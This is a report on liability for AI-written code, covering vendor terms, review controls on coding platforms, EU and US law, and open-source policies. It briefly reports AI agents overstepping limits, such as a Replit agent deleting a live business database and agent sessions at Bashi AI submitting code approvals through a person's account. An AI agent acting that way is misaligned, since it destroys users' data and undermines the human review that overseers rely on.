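| Vendor covers copyright claims over output | No | Yes, with exclusions | No | Yes, on some plans, with exclusions |
| User covers claims against the vendor | Yes, very broadly | For inputs and forbidden uses | Only if the user is a business | For the customer's content, apps and forbidden uses |

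The Anthropic columns come from the company's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and *Commercial Terms of Service*. The last column uses the May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks contract changes, describes the same 12-month cap in a version dated January 2026 (*OpenAI Business Terms*, 2026).

Suppose a freelancer pays $20 a month for an assistant, and a fault in its code causes a $5,000 loss. Under the individual terms, the freelancer could recover at most $120 from Anthropic or $240 from OpenAI, and only with a valid legal claim, which is hard to make against a company that promised nothing about quality. A business that pays $30,000 a year and loses $500,000 could recover at most $30,000. Anthropic also bars business customers from claiming for lost profits and lost data, which may be the main losses when an agent deletes a live database.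 These limits apply only as far as the law allows.

Anthropic applies its individual terms to Claude Code when people use it through a Free, Pro or Max plan, and its commercial terms when they use it with an API key. A freelancer who does client work on a Pro plan therefore promises to cover claims against Anthropic over any product built with the service. A company with an API key makes a much narrower promise, and Anthropic covers copyright claims against the company.

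Farrag and Saber searched GitHub's contracts for 21 expressions of a duty to check output. GitHub's terms for individual users, in force since April 2026, make the user responsible for reviewing, testing and validating output before using it. Its 951-word terms for business customers' AI services contain none of the 21 expressions, and the other two business documents they searched impose no such duty either. Anthropic states the duty in both of its contracts, and the coding-tool vendor Sourcegraph states it in AI terms even shorter than GitHub's. The omission doesn't prove that GitHub's business customers have no duty to check, because business contracts often leave out duties that the law already implies, and the terms refer to Microsoft documents that Farrag and Saber didn't search.

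Developers could easily be unaware of any of this. Treude notes that they may see the terms only when they create an account, and that the product rarely reminds them of their obligations. Even careful readers could be confused. Farrag and Saber found that GitHub's April 2026 terms refer business users of Copilot to a document that, according to its opening, had been replaced the month before.

### Protection against copying, but not against bugs

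In their business contracts, both vendors promise to pay what eligible customers end up owing if a third party claims that AI output infringes its copyright, and neither applies its liability cap to that promise. The promise does not cover faulty code, such as code that miscalculates refunds, so a company might have almost no cover for the resulting losses.

There is a reasonable argument for this. Vendors are better placed than users to prevent copying, because they choose the training data and users can't inspect it. But a wrong refund often depends on facts that only the customer knows.

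But ordinary work can easily break the conditions of the copyright promise. OpenAI's indemnity doesn't apply if the customer modified the output or combined it with products from elsewhere. Developers routinely do both, and even fixing a bug in the agent's code counts as modifying it, so careful checking could weaken a customer's protection. Anthropic's exclusion is narrower and applies only "to the extent" that a claim arises from the customer's modification. Its promise seems more likely to hold if the customer didn't change the copied part.

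The OpenAI promise also lapses if customers switched off or ignored a relevant safety or citation feature. Similarly, under a 2024 version of its *GitHub Offerings*, Microsoft would defend Copilot customers against copyright claims only if they had set the tool's filter for duplicate code to "Block". Such conditions at least reward a precaution that takes little effort, provided that someone at the customer's company knows about the setting.

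Whether a customer is indemnified can also depend on the plan. OpenAI extends the indemnity to API customers and to its Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare plans. The clause doesn't mention ChatGPT Business, although the same section of the terms covers that plan's accounts. The indemnity excludes beta features.

The exclusions matter even more in design. Both vendors exclude trademark claims over output used in trade, such as a logo. Both also exclude infringement that the customer knew about or should have known about. A professional app designer who delivered a near-copy of Apple's weather app, like the ones Figma's tool produced, would struggle to show that they had no reason to know. OpenAI also warns that other users may receive similar output, and it gives a customer no rights over that output, so a client who pays for a unique illustration may own it and still see something very similar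 elsewhere.

### Whether a check is compulsory, and who does it

Contracts tell users to check an agent's work, but software platforms determine whether the work can go ahead without a check. Farrag and Saber compared the two for four coding agents: GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. They collected the agents' documentation, GitHub's controls and 18 policy documents from seven vendors in August 2026, then divided the work into nine steps, from assigning a task to releasing the result.

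At each step they asked whether the platform holds the work back until a check takes place, and whether a person carries out that check. Research on AI oversight often merges these into a single scale of how much human control there is. Keeping them apart shows that a compulsory check may involve no person:

| | A person checks | Software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Work has to wait | Copilot's cloud agent can't approve or merge its own pull request | Cursor's agent approves changes that it rates as low-risk |
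| Work can go ahead | Claude Code's documentation advises users to review changes before merging | Cursor's Bugbot looks for bugs in every pull request |

Of the 18 controls that Farrag and Saber classified, 15 make the work wait. But teams can turn 13 of those on or off, or may be able to bypass them. For nine of the 15, the vendor's documentation doesn't state whether the control is on by default, so Farrag and Saber had to infer it. A team that assumes the platform enforces review may therefore have no review rule in place.

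Even strict rules can have workarounds. GitHub doesn't let the cloud agent merge its own work, but another feature lets a user tell a Copilot session to fix whatever is blocking a pull request and merge it as soon as the rules allow. Requiring a human check also does little to guarantee a careful one. By default, GitHub requires approval before running tests on the cloud agent's code, but someone can give that approval with one click without reading anything.

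### A product that approves, and a user who answers for it

Cursor's terms, last updated in August 2026, make users responsible for evaluating the AI's suggestions and for all the risks of using them. Cursor also sells a product that does some of this evaluation. It estimates how risky a pull request is and approves it if the risk is below a limit the user has set. It won't approve a change if one of Cursor's AI reviewers has found a problem that needs a person's attention. Cursor warns in its documentation that the product doesn't replace a full code review.

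Farrag and Saber don't call this a contradiction. Someone who hands a job to an assistant can remain responsible for it, as a manager does. They object that GitHub's record of the approval may look the same whether a person studied the change or Cursor's software rated it. GitHub's audit log, its history of who did what, can mark an action as an agent's. But Cursor's approver runs under the login of the user who set it up or under a shared team account, and Farrag and Saber found no page showing that GitHub would mark either one as an agent.

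Cursor offers a feature that resembles what happened at Bashi AI, where agent sessions submitted approvals through Manji's account. GitHub announced a similar feature on 1 September 2026, when it began letting administrators allow Copilot's code review to count as an approval. GitHub's feature is off by default.

Since before AI agents existed, teams have used software that automatically approves and merges routine updates to the packages they depend on, usually under a fixed rule such as "merge minor updates if the tests pass". A person can read that rule and work out what it will let through. Cursor's product judges the content of each change, so the person who set the risk limit may not be able to predict which changes it will approve.

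### No record that anyone checked

Farrag and Saber found no record, at any of the nine steps or for any of the four agents, that would show whether the user had fulfilled the duty to check. GitHub's audit log records that someone submitted a review, but not whether they approved the change or only commented on it, or what they looked at. The log keeps these entries for 180 days.

The gap is narrower than that suggests. Yu and colleagues could tell approvals from other reviews in their collection of GitHub pull requests, so the pull request preserves the verdict even though the audit log leaves it out. Neither is guaranteed to preserve the reasons. Farrag and Saber cite work by Peralta and colleagues, who inspected 717 agent pull requests and found no visible reason for the decision in 33.1% of the rejected ones.

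A claim that something doesn't exist is also easy to get wrong. Farrag and Saber originally made eight narrower claims that a vendor's documentation lacked something, and later readers refuted five of them. Those readers also checked the pages behind the broader claim and found no counterexample, but a vendor could still keep such a record without describing it publicly.

Even before AI, an approval never showed what a human reviewer had understood, but now the approver may be software.

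### One change from assignment to failure

Suppose a developer asks Copilot's cloud agent to write the billing function from the earlier experiment, and the agent's version doesn't handle refunds. The developer uses GitHub under its individual terms, and the team requires a second person's approval.

| Step | Duty in the contract | Record on GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer assigns the issue | None | Who assigned it |
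| 2. The agent plans the work | None | The plan, in the agent's session |
| 3. The agent writes the code | None until somebody uses it | The agent as author, the developer as co-author |
| 4. The agent opens a pull request | None | The pull request |
| 5. The developer lets the tests run | Test the output before use | The test run |
| 6. A colleague reads the change | Review and validate the output before use | A comment, if the colleague writes one |
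| 7. The colleague approves | None | A submitted review |
| 8. The developer merges | None | The merge |
| 9. The team releases the new version | None | An approval, if the team requires one |
| 10. Customers receive wrong bills | The user answers for the output | Nothing about whether anybody tested a refund |

The duties in the table come from the contract's general instruction to review, test and validate output. The contract doesn't divide the work into these steps, so the table lists each duty where a team would normally do it. None of the 18 policy documents assigns responsibility step by step. Where words such as "assignment" and "approval" appear, they refer to things like transferring the contract or approving a payment method.

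The platform's rules and the contract also concern different people. When a team requires approvals, GitHub doesn't count approval from the developer who assigned the task, because it wants an independent reviewer. The contract makes "the user" responsible but doesn't specify whether the colleague's review fulfils the developer's duty. If the developer and the colleague each assumed that the other had tested a refund, the records would be identical to those in the table.

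After the failure, the company can establish who assigned, approved and merged the change, and when, but it can't tell whether the colleague who reviewed it tried a refund and misread the result or never thought of refunds. The remedy is a clearer display in the first case and a better list of requirements in the second.

Asking reviewers to write down what they checked would help a little. But Bainbridge's plant operators could fill in a log without noticing what the numbers were, and Farrag and Saber acknowledge the objection that a required note may prove only that someone wrote it. A saved test is better evidence. If the colleague adds one that includes a refund, anyone can run it later and see what it would have caught.

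### Blame without control

Farrag and Saber criticise this arrangement using two ideas from earlier work on automation. One is Madeleine Clare Elish's "moral crumple zone", in which the person closest to a failure takes the blame for it despite having had little real control. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, a person takes the impact, which protects the reputation of the machine and its makers.

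The idea fits a developer whose employer has doubled the output target and left no time for reading. The records show the developer's name on the merge but contain nothing about the target. The vendor's contract is only part of the cause. Under a business plan, the contract is between the vendor and the employer, so any blame that reaches the developer comes from the employer. A freelancer on an individual plan is bound directly by the vendor's terms.

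Elish worries that the wrong person gets the blame. Andreas Matthias identified a different problem, the "responsibility gap", in which there may be nobody who deserves the blame. When the people who operate a machine can't fully predict what it will do, it may be unfair to hold them responsible for the result, and the machine can't be responsible either.

A contract can close this gap financially by making users pay for things they couldn't have predicted, but it doesn't settle whether they deserve blame. A developer can't predict which of an agent's changes will be faulty, but can predict that some will be, and so can decide to check them. The gap is wider when the fault was also hard to find. Dissanayake and colleagues planted silent defects, one of which 11 of 12 participants missed, and it would be harsh to call them all negligent.

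### The vendors' case

Vendors have good reasons to leave most of the responsibility with users. Unlike the vendor, the user can tell whether a function will go into a weekend project or a payment system. Users also decide which files an agent can open and whether it can reach live data. OpenAI makes this argument in the first sentence of its clause on agents, noting that users decide what "access, authority, and instructions" to give agents.

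A vendor that charges $20 a month can't insure its customers against $500,000 losses without charging far more or refusing risky work. Anthropic tells individual users that it wouldn't offer the service on these terms without the limits on its liability. Developers who use an assistant for low-risk work might prefer a cheap tool without insurance to an expensive one with it.

These arguments are most convincing when the user has the knowledge and the control. Under the principle that the party who can most easily prevent a loss should bear it, the developer should answer for errors involving an unusual refund rule. The arguments are weaker when the vendor's own choices cause the problem, as with Figma's unvetted example screens or Replit's failure to separate test databases from live ones automatically.

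Users don't choose all the permissions, since auto mode is now Claude Code's default on several plans. In that mode, Claude Code by default stops the agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved, so a vendor can also use defaults to require human review.

The liability caps depend on what the customer paid, not on who could have prevented the fault. A company that paid $30,000 over the year could recover no more than that under either vendor's standard cap, whether the loss came from a billing rule that only its own staff knew or from a dangerous default that the vendor could have changed for every customer.

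## What law and project rules say about responsibility

A vendor's contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who loses family photos to a faulty app never accepted the terms of the assistant that wrote its code, so the law determines what they can claim. From 9 December 2026, European Union law makes software companies pay for some kinds of harm even if they checked their code carefully. In the United States, a customer usually has to prove carelessness, and even then may recover nothing for a purely financial loss.

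### Software as a product in the EU

The new EU rules are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive. It replaces a law from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. (The original text said 9 December, until an official correction in May 2026.)

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), as adopted, lists software as a product. Its explanatory recitals add that this includes AI systems and programs that run in the cloud. To establish liability, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was at fault.

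The manufacturer is whoever develops the product, or has someone else make it and sells it under their own name. A firm that uses a coding agent to write its app is therefore the app's manufacturer, and so is a shop that commissions an app from a freelancer and puts its own logo on it. Volunteers who write open-source software outside any business are exempt. If a company builds their code into its product, the company is responsible for the defects.

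A manufacturer that checked its product carefully can still be liable for a defect. It can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, though countries may restrict this defence. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, one programmer fixed even the hardest silent defect, so a court would be unlikely to consider it undiscoverable. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" wouldn't help much either, because under the recitals a warning alone doesn't make a defective product safe.

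A customer with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include pull requests, test results and agent transcripts. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

Each member state must write the directive into its own law by 9 December. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's parliament passed its version in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). A directive doesn't directly bind private companies, so Austrian customers may have to rely on the old law for a while.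 Courts must interpret that law in line with the new directive as far as they can.

The new manufacturers include people like Januschewsky, a communications professional who builds tools with Claude Code and was about to let other people test an app for the first time. Januschewsky argues that the new liability matters more to small firms that build software than the EU's AI Act does.

### Losses that don't count

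The directive covers only people, not companies, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work. It also excludes data used for any professional purpose, even if the owner also used the data privately.

Many of the failures described earlier therefore fall outside the directive. Replit's agent deleted a business database. Moltbook exposed private messages, but the directive leaves leaks to data protection law. A billing function that ignores refunds causes a purely financial loss, which by itself can't trigger liability under the directive. The error also isn't a defect under the directive, which defines defects by safety rather than by whether a product does its job.

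People can still claim for these losses under a contract or national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 over whether to revive it. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. The revised product liability directive already treats AI much like that charger when AI injures someone or destroys their property. The larger gap is in financial and professional losses, which faulty code often causes.

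### Whether a customer can reach the vendor

A customer might prefer to sue the vendor of the coding assistant, which has far more money than a three-person firm. The customer could argue that the AI-written code is a defective component. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product, and the customer can claim the full amount from either.

The recitals are an obstacle because they treat "the mere source code of software" as information, not a product, and a coding assistant delivers source code. The customer could reply that the directive defines a component as "any item, whether tangible or intangible", and that the harm came from the code running as part of an app. Even then, the vendor could avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the app's design or from the firm's instructions, which might include its prompts.

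The customer could also argue that the assistant itself was defective. The recitals say foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. Vendors know that some developers approve code they haven't read, so the customer might argue that a safe assistant has to allow for this. A vendor would answer that reviewing code before release is the developer's job. No court has ruled on either argument under the new rules, which don't yet apply.

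The case against a vendor is much clearer when its tool does the damage directly. If an agent wipes a hobbyist's family photos while tidying a folder, a product has destroyed private data and no other company's app was involved. The vendor's liability cap wouldn't limit that claim, because companies can't use contracts to limit what they owe an injured person under the directive. However, the directive may not cover any of the loss if the same agent deletes a company's whole database.

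### Security duties and human oversight

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties for manufacturers of digital products, including apps and computer programs. These duties apply whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, and any severe security incident. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

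The act's main requirements, which start on 11 December 2027, include designing products securely, taking care with third-party components and supplying security updates. These duties don't provide compensation themselves, but a breach can help a customer who sues, because a court presumes a product defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the customer suffered.

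The AI Act's rules on human oversight address over-reliance, but they apply to high-risk AI systems, and Farrag and Saber point out that nothing in the act's classification makes coding agents high-risk. The high-risk examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or controls critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, and it specifically mentions automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it.

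If a developer used a coding agent to build one of those systems, such as a CV sorter, the sorter would need human oversight when recruiters use it, but Articles 14 and 26 wouldn't require a person to read the agent's pull requests. The high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as CV sorters, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and toys, according to CADE Project's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

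### Negligence and financial loss in the United States

In the US, liability for faulty software falls mostly under state law. To win a negligence case, a customer has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a loss the law recognises. Careful checking is therefore a defence, unlike under the EU directive, and a saved test or a detailed review could help a firm prove that it checked carefully.

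One well-known test of negligence resembles the cost model of checking. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. In the earlier billing example, a $60 review prevented an average loss of $150, so skipping it would be negligent under this test. The formula counts everyone's losses, so this holds even though the developer would bear only 30% of the loss. Courts seldom have such exact figures, but the principle supports the view that more dangerous code needs more checking.

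The economic loss rule blocks many of these claims. Broadly, someone who suffers only a financial loss can't recover it by suing for negligence and has to rely on a contract, if they have one. The rule keeps one mistake from creating unlimited liability to strangers, and leaves businesses to divide financial risks among themselves. States recognise different exceptions.

The rule matters less if the customer also suffers an injury or property damage, but courts have disagreed about whether data is property that can be damaged. In a 2000 case involving the distributor Ingram Micro, a federal court in Arizona treated the loss of programming data as physical damage. Three years later, in a case involving America Online, a federal appeals court decided that data and software weren't tangible property. Both courts were interpreting insurance policies, so neither case settles what a customer can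 claim for negligence.

Contracts can further limit a buyer's legal options. Under the commercial code that nearly every state has adopted, a seller can usually disclaim implied promises of quality and cap what it owes, unless a court finds the terms unconscionable. Courts often apply these rules to software.

US product liability law can also apply without proof of carelessness, but courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product. However, in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a family's product claims over a Character.AI chatbot proceed. That case concerned a teenager's death, not lost data or money. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability rules. It will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it when the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

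The best-known US case about AI-written code, *Doe v. GitHub*, is about copying. In November 2022, anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, alleging that Copilot reproduced open-source code without the credit and licence terms its authors required. In 2024, the judge dismissed the claims that the companies had unlawfully removed copyright information, because the programmers hadn't shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their work. The judge allowed an appeal on whether the law requires identical copies, and let the claims for breach of open-source licences proceed. The case may affect what vendors owe the people whose code they train on, but it can't establish who pays for damage caused by faulty AI-written code.

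### One app, two legal systems

Suppose a three-person firm releases a photo storage app in January 2027. A coding agent wrote the function that removes duplicates, but the function also deletes pictures that haven't finished uploading. The firm's tests passed and a freelancer approved the change. The app's customers include 400 parents who each pay €80 to recover family pictures and a wedding photographer who loses €10,000 in fees.

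| Claim | EU, under laws based on the directive | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Parents against the firm | €80 each, without proof of carelessness | Contract, within the app's terms, or negligence if a court treats the photos as property |
| Photographer against the firm | Nothing under the directive, so contract or national negligence law | The same routes as the parents, but the lost fees may be harder to recover |
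| Customers against the AI vendor | Untested for the parents, nothing under the directive for the photographer | Negligence, with the economic loss rule in the way |
| Firm against the AI vendor | Contract, and perhaps a share of what it paid the parents | Contract, up to the vendor's cap |
| Firm against the freelancer | Contract or national negligence law | Mainly contract |

The parents' EU claims add up to €32,000. Even if the old EU law had covered data, its €500 threshold for property damage would have excluded every claim. The new law has no such threshold. If the parents could download the pictures again for free, they would have no recovery costs to claim, so good backups would protect the firm as well as its customers.

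If the firm had launched the app in 2025, the old rules would still apply, unless a later update changed the app so substantially that the law treated it as a new product.

The photographer has lost far more than any parent but has the weaker claim in both systems. The firm probably can't recover much of its own loss from the vendor either, because vendors' contracts cap liability. The firm's best protection may be insurance, if the policy covers lost data.

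### What projects require of contributors

Claims for damages are of little use to open-source projects, because their contributors are often volunteers and their licences disclaim liability. The projects control AI-written code mainly by deciding what to merge.

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, allows AI-assisted patches. Every patch needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a person certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel's guidance on coding assistants forbids AI agents from adding this line. The person who submits the patch must review all AI-generated code, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution. The review requirement is important because the sign-off certifies only the code's legal origin, not its quality. Patches should also include an "Assisted-by" line that names the tool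 and model.

LLVM, a project that makes compilers and related tools, has a similar policy. Contributors have to read and review AI-generated code before they ask anyone else to, and should be able to answer questions about it. This addresses the problem of contributors saving time by passing unchecked work to reviewers.

Other projects have banned such code. Gentoo, a version of Linux, did so in April 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethical concerns. A month later, the operating system NetBSD began presuming that AI-generated code was legally tainted and requiring written permission for it. QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another, adopted a ban in June 2025 because contributors couldn't be sure they had the right to license an AI's output. That concern applies even to flawless code, so more careful testing wouldn't resolve it.

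### Sign-off at companies and in the professions

Employers can add their own rules, such as the peer review that Amazon required for access to live systems after its December outage. Such a rule rarely changes who compensates the customer, because an employer is normally liable for mistakes its employees make at work. But it does make someone responsible for checking, so the employer knows whom to ask when something goes wrong.

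Older evidence suggests that approving code without discussion is less useful than actively taking part in its review. McIntosh and colleagues, cited by Farrag and Saber, found that components in three open-source projects had more defects after release if few people had taken part in reviewing them. Those components may have differed from the rest in other ways, so this doesn't prove that more discussion would have prevented the defects.

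Architects and engineers have a stricter form of sign-off. In the US, states license them and require a professional's seal on the plans for many buildings. An engineer who seals a plan accepts responsibility for it, and can lose their licence for sealing work they didn't prepare or properly supervise. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbids members to sign plans not prepared under their "direction and control".

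The society's ethics board has applied this principle to AI in a hypothetical case about an engineer who used an AI drafting tool. The client noticed that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked required safety features. The board decided that the engineer's failure to keep proper control of the work was unethical, but that using the tool was not unethical in itself.

Most software developers and interface designers have no comparable licence to lose. The council that writes US engineering licensing exams dropped its software engineering exam in 2019 because few people took it. An engineer's seal also suits a building better than an app that changes every day, because the engineer can review the building's final plans, while the app's code may never be final.

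### Which rules people follow

Disclosure rules depend on honesty, and contributors may have a reason not to be honest. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examined 349,156 pull requests that were opened between January 2025 and May 2026 and changed configuration files that set up servers, networks and access rights. The paper counted AI use as disclosed if an agent's account had opened the pull request or its description carried an agent's signature. It called AI use "silent" if a person's or bot's account had opened the pull request and only the individual commits, the saved steps within the change, contained traces of an agent.

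By their figures, undisclosed agent pull requests outnumbered disclosed ones by more than two to one. A project was 8.4 percentage points less likely to merge disclosed agent work than human work of the same type. For most types of change, projects merged undisclosed agent work about as often as human work.

Many projects don't require disclosure, and anyone who looks can see a trace in a commit, so this doesn't show that thousands of people broke a rule. People who removed every trace would have counted as human authors, so the true amount of undisclosed AI use is probably higher. The label may not have caused the rejections, since an agent working from its own account may get less human help before it submits. In the experiment with Microsoft engineers, disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on ratings. But contributors who believe that disclosure hurts their chances still have a reason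 to avoid it.

Bans are even harder to enforce, because reviewers often can't tell whether AI wrote a good patch. In Shen and Tamkin's two pilots, many of the paid online participants used AI after being told not to, though members of a project may care more about its rules. A ban still lets maintainers reject obvious AI submissions without a long argument about their quality.

| Rule | Example | What it can do | How it fails | Evidence on compliance |
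|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The kernel's "Assisted-by" line | Tell reviewers what they are reading | Contributors leave it out | Many pull requests show AI traces only in their commits |
| Ban | Gentoo, QEMU | Save reviewers' time and avoid doubtful copyright | Reviewers can't recognise AI code | A quarter or more of participants broke a similar rule in two pilots |
| Named human responsibility | The kernel's sign-off, an engineer's seal | Identify who has to answer for the work | The person signs without checking | Agents submitted 27% of valid approvals at Bashi AI |

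Unlike the other two rules, naming a responsible person works even if nobody can tell how the code was made. The experiment by Mosier and colleagues also suggests that feeling accountable can improve checking. But the approvals at Bashi AI showed that knowing who is responsible tells us little about what that person did.

Lawyers have had the same trouble, even though they risk formal penalties. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The judge knew whom to hold responsible because a lawyer had signed the filing, but having to sign it hadn't made anyone look up the cases.
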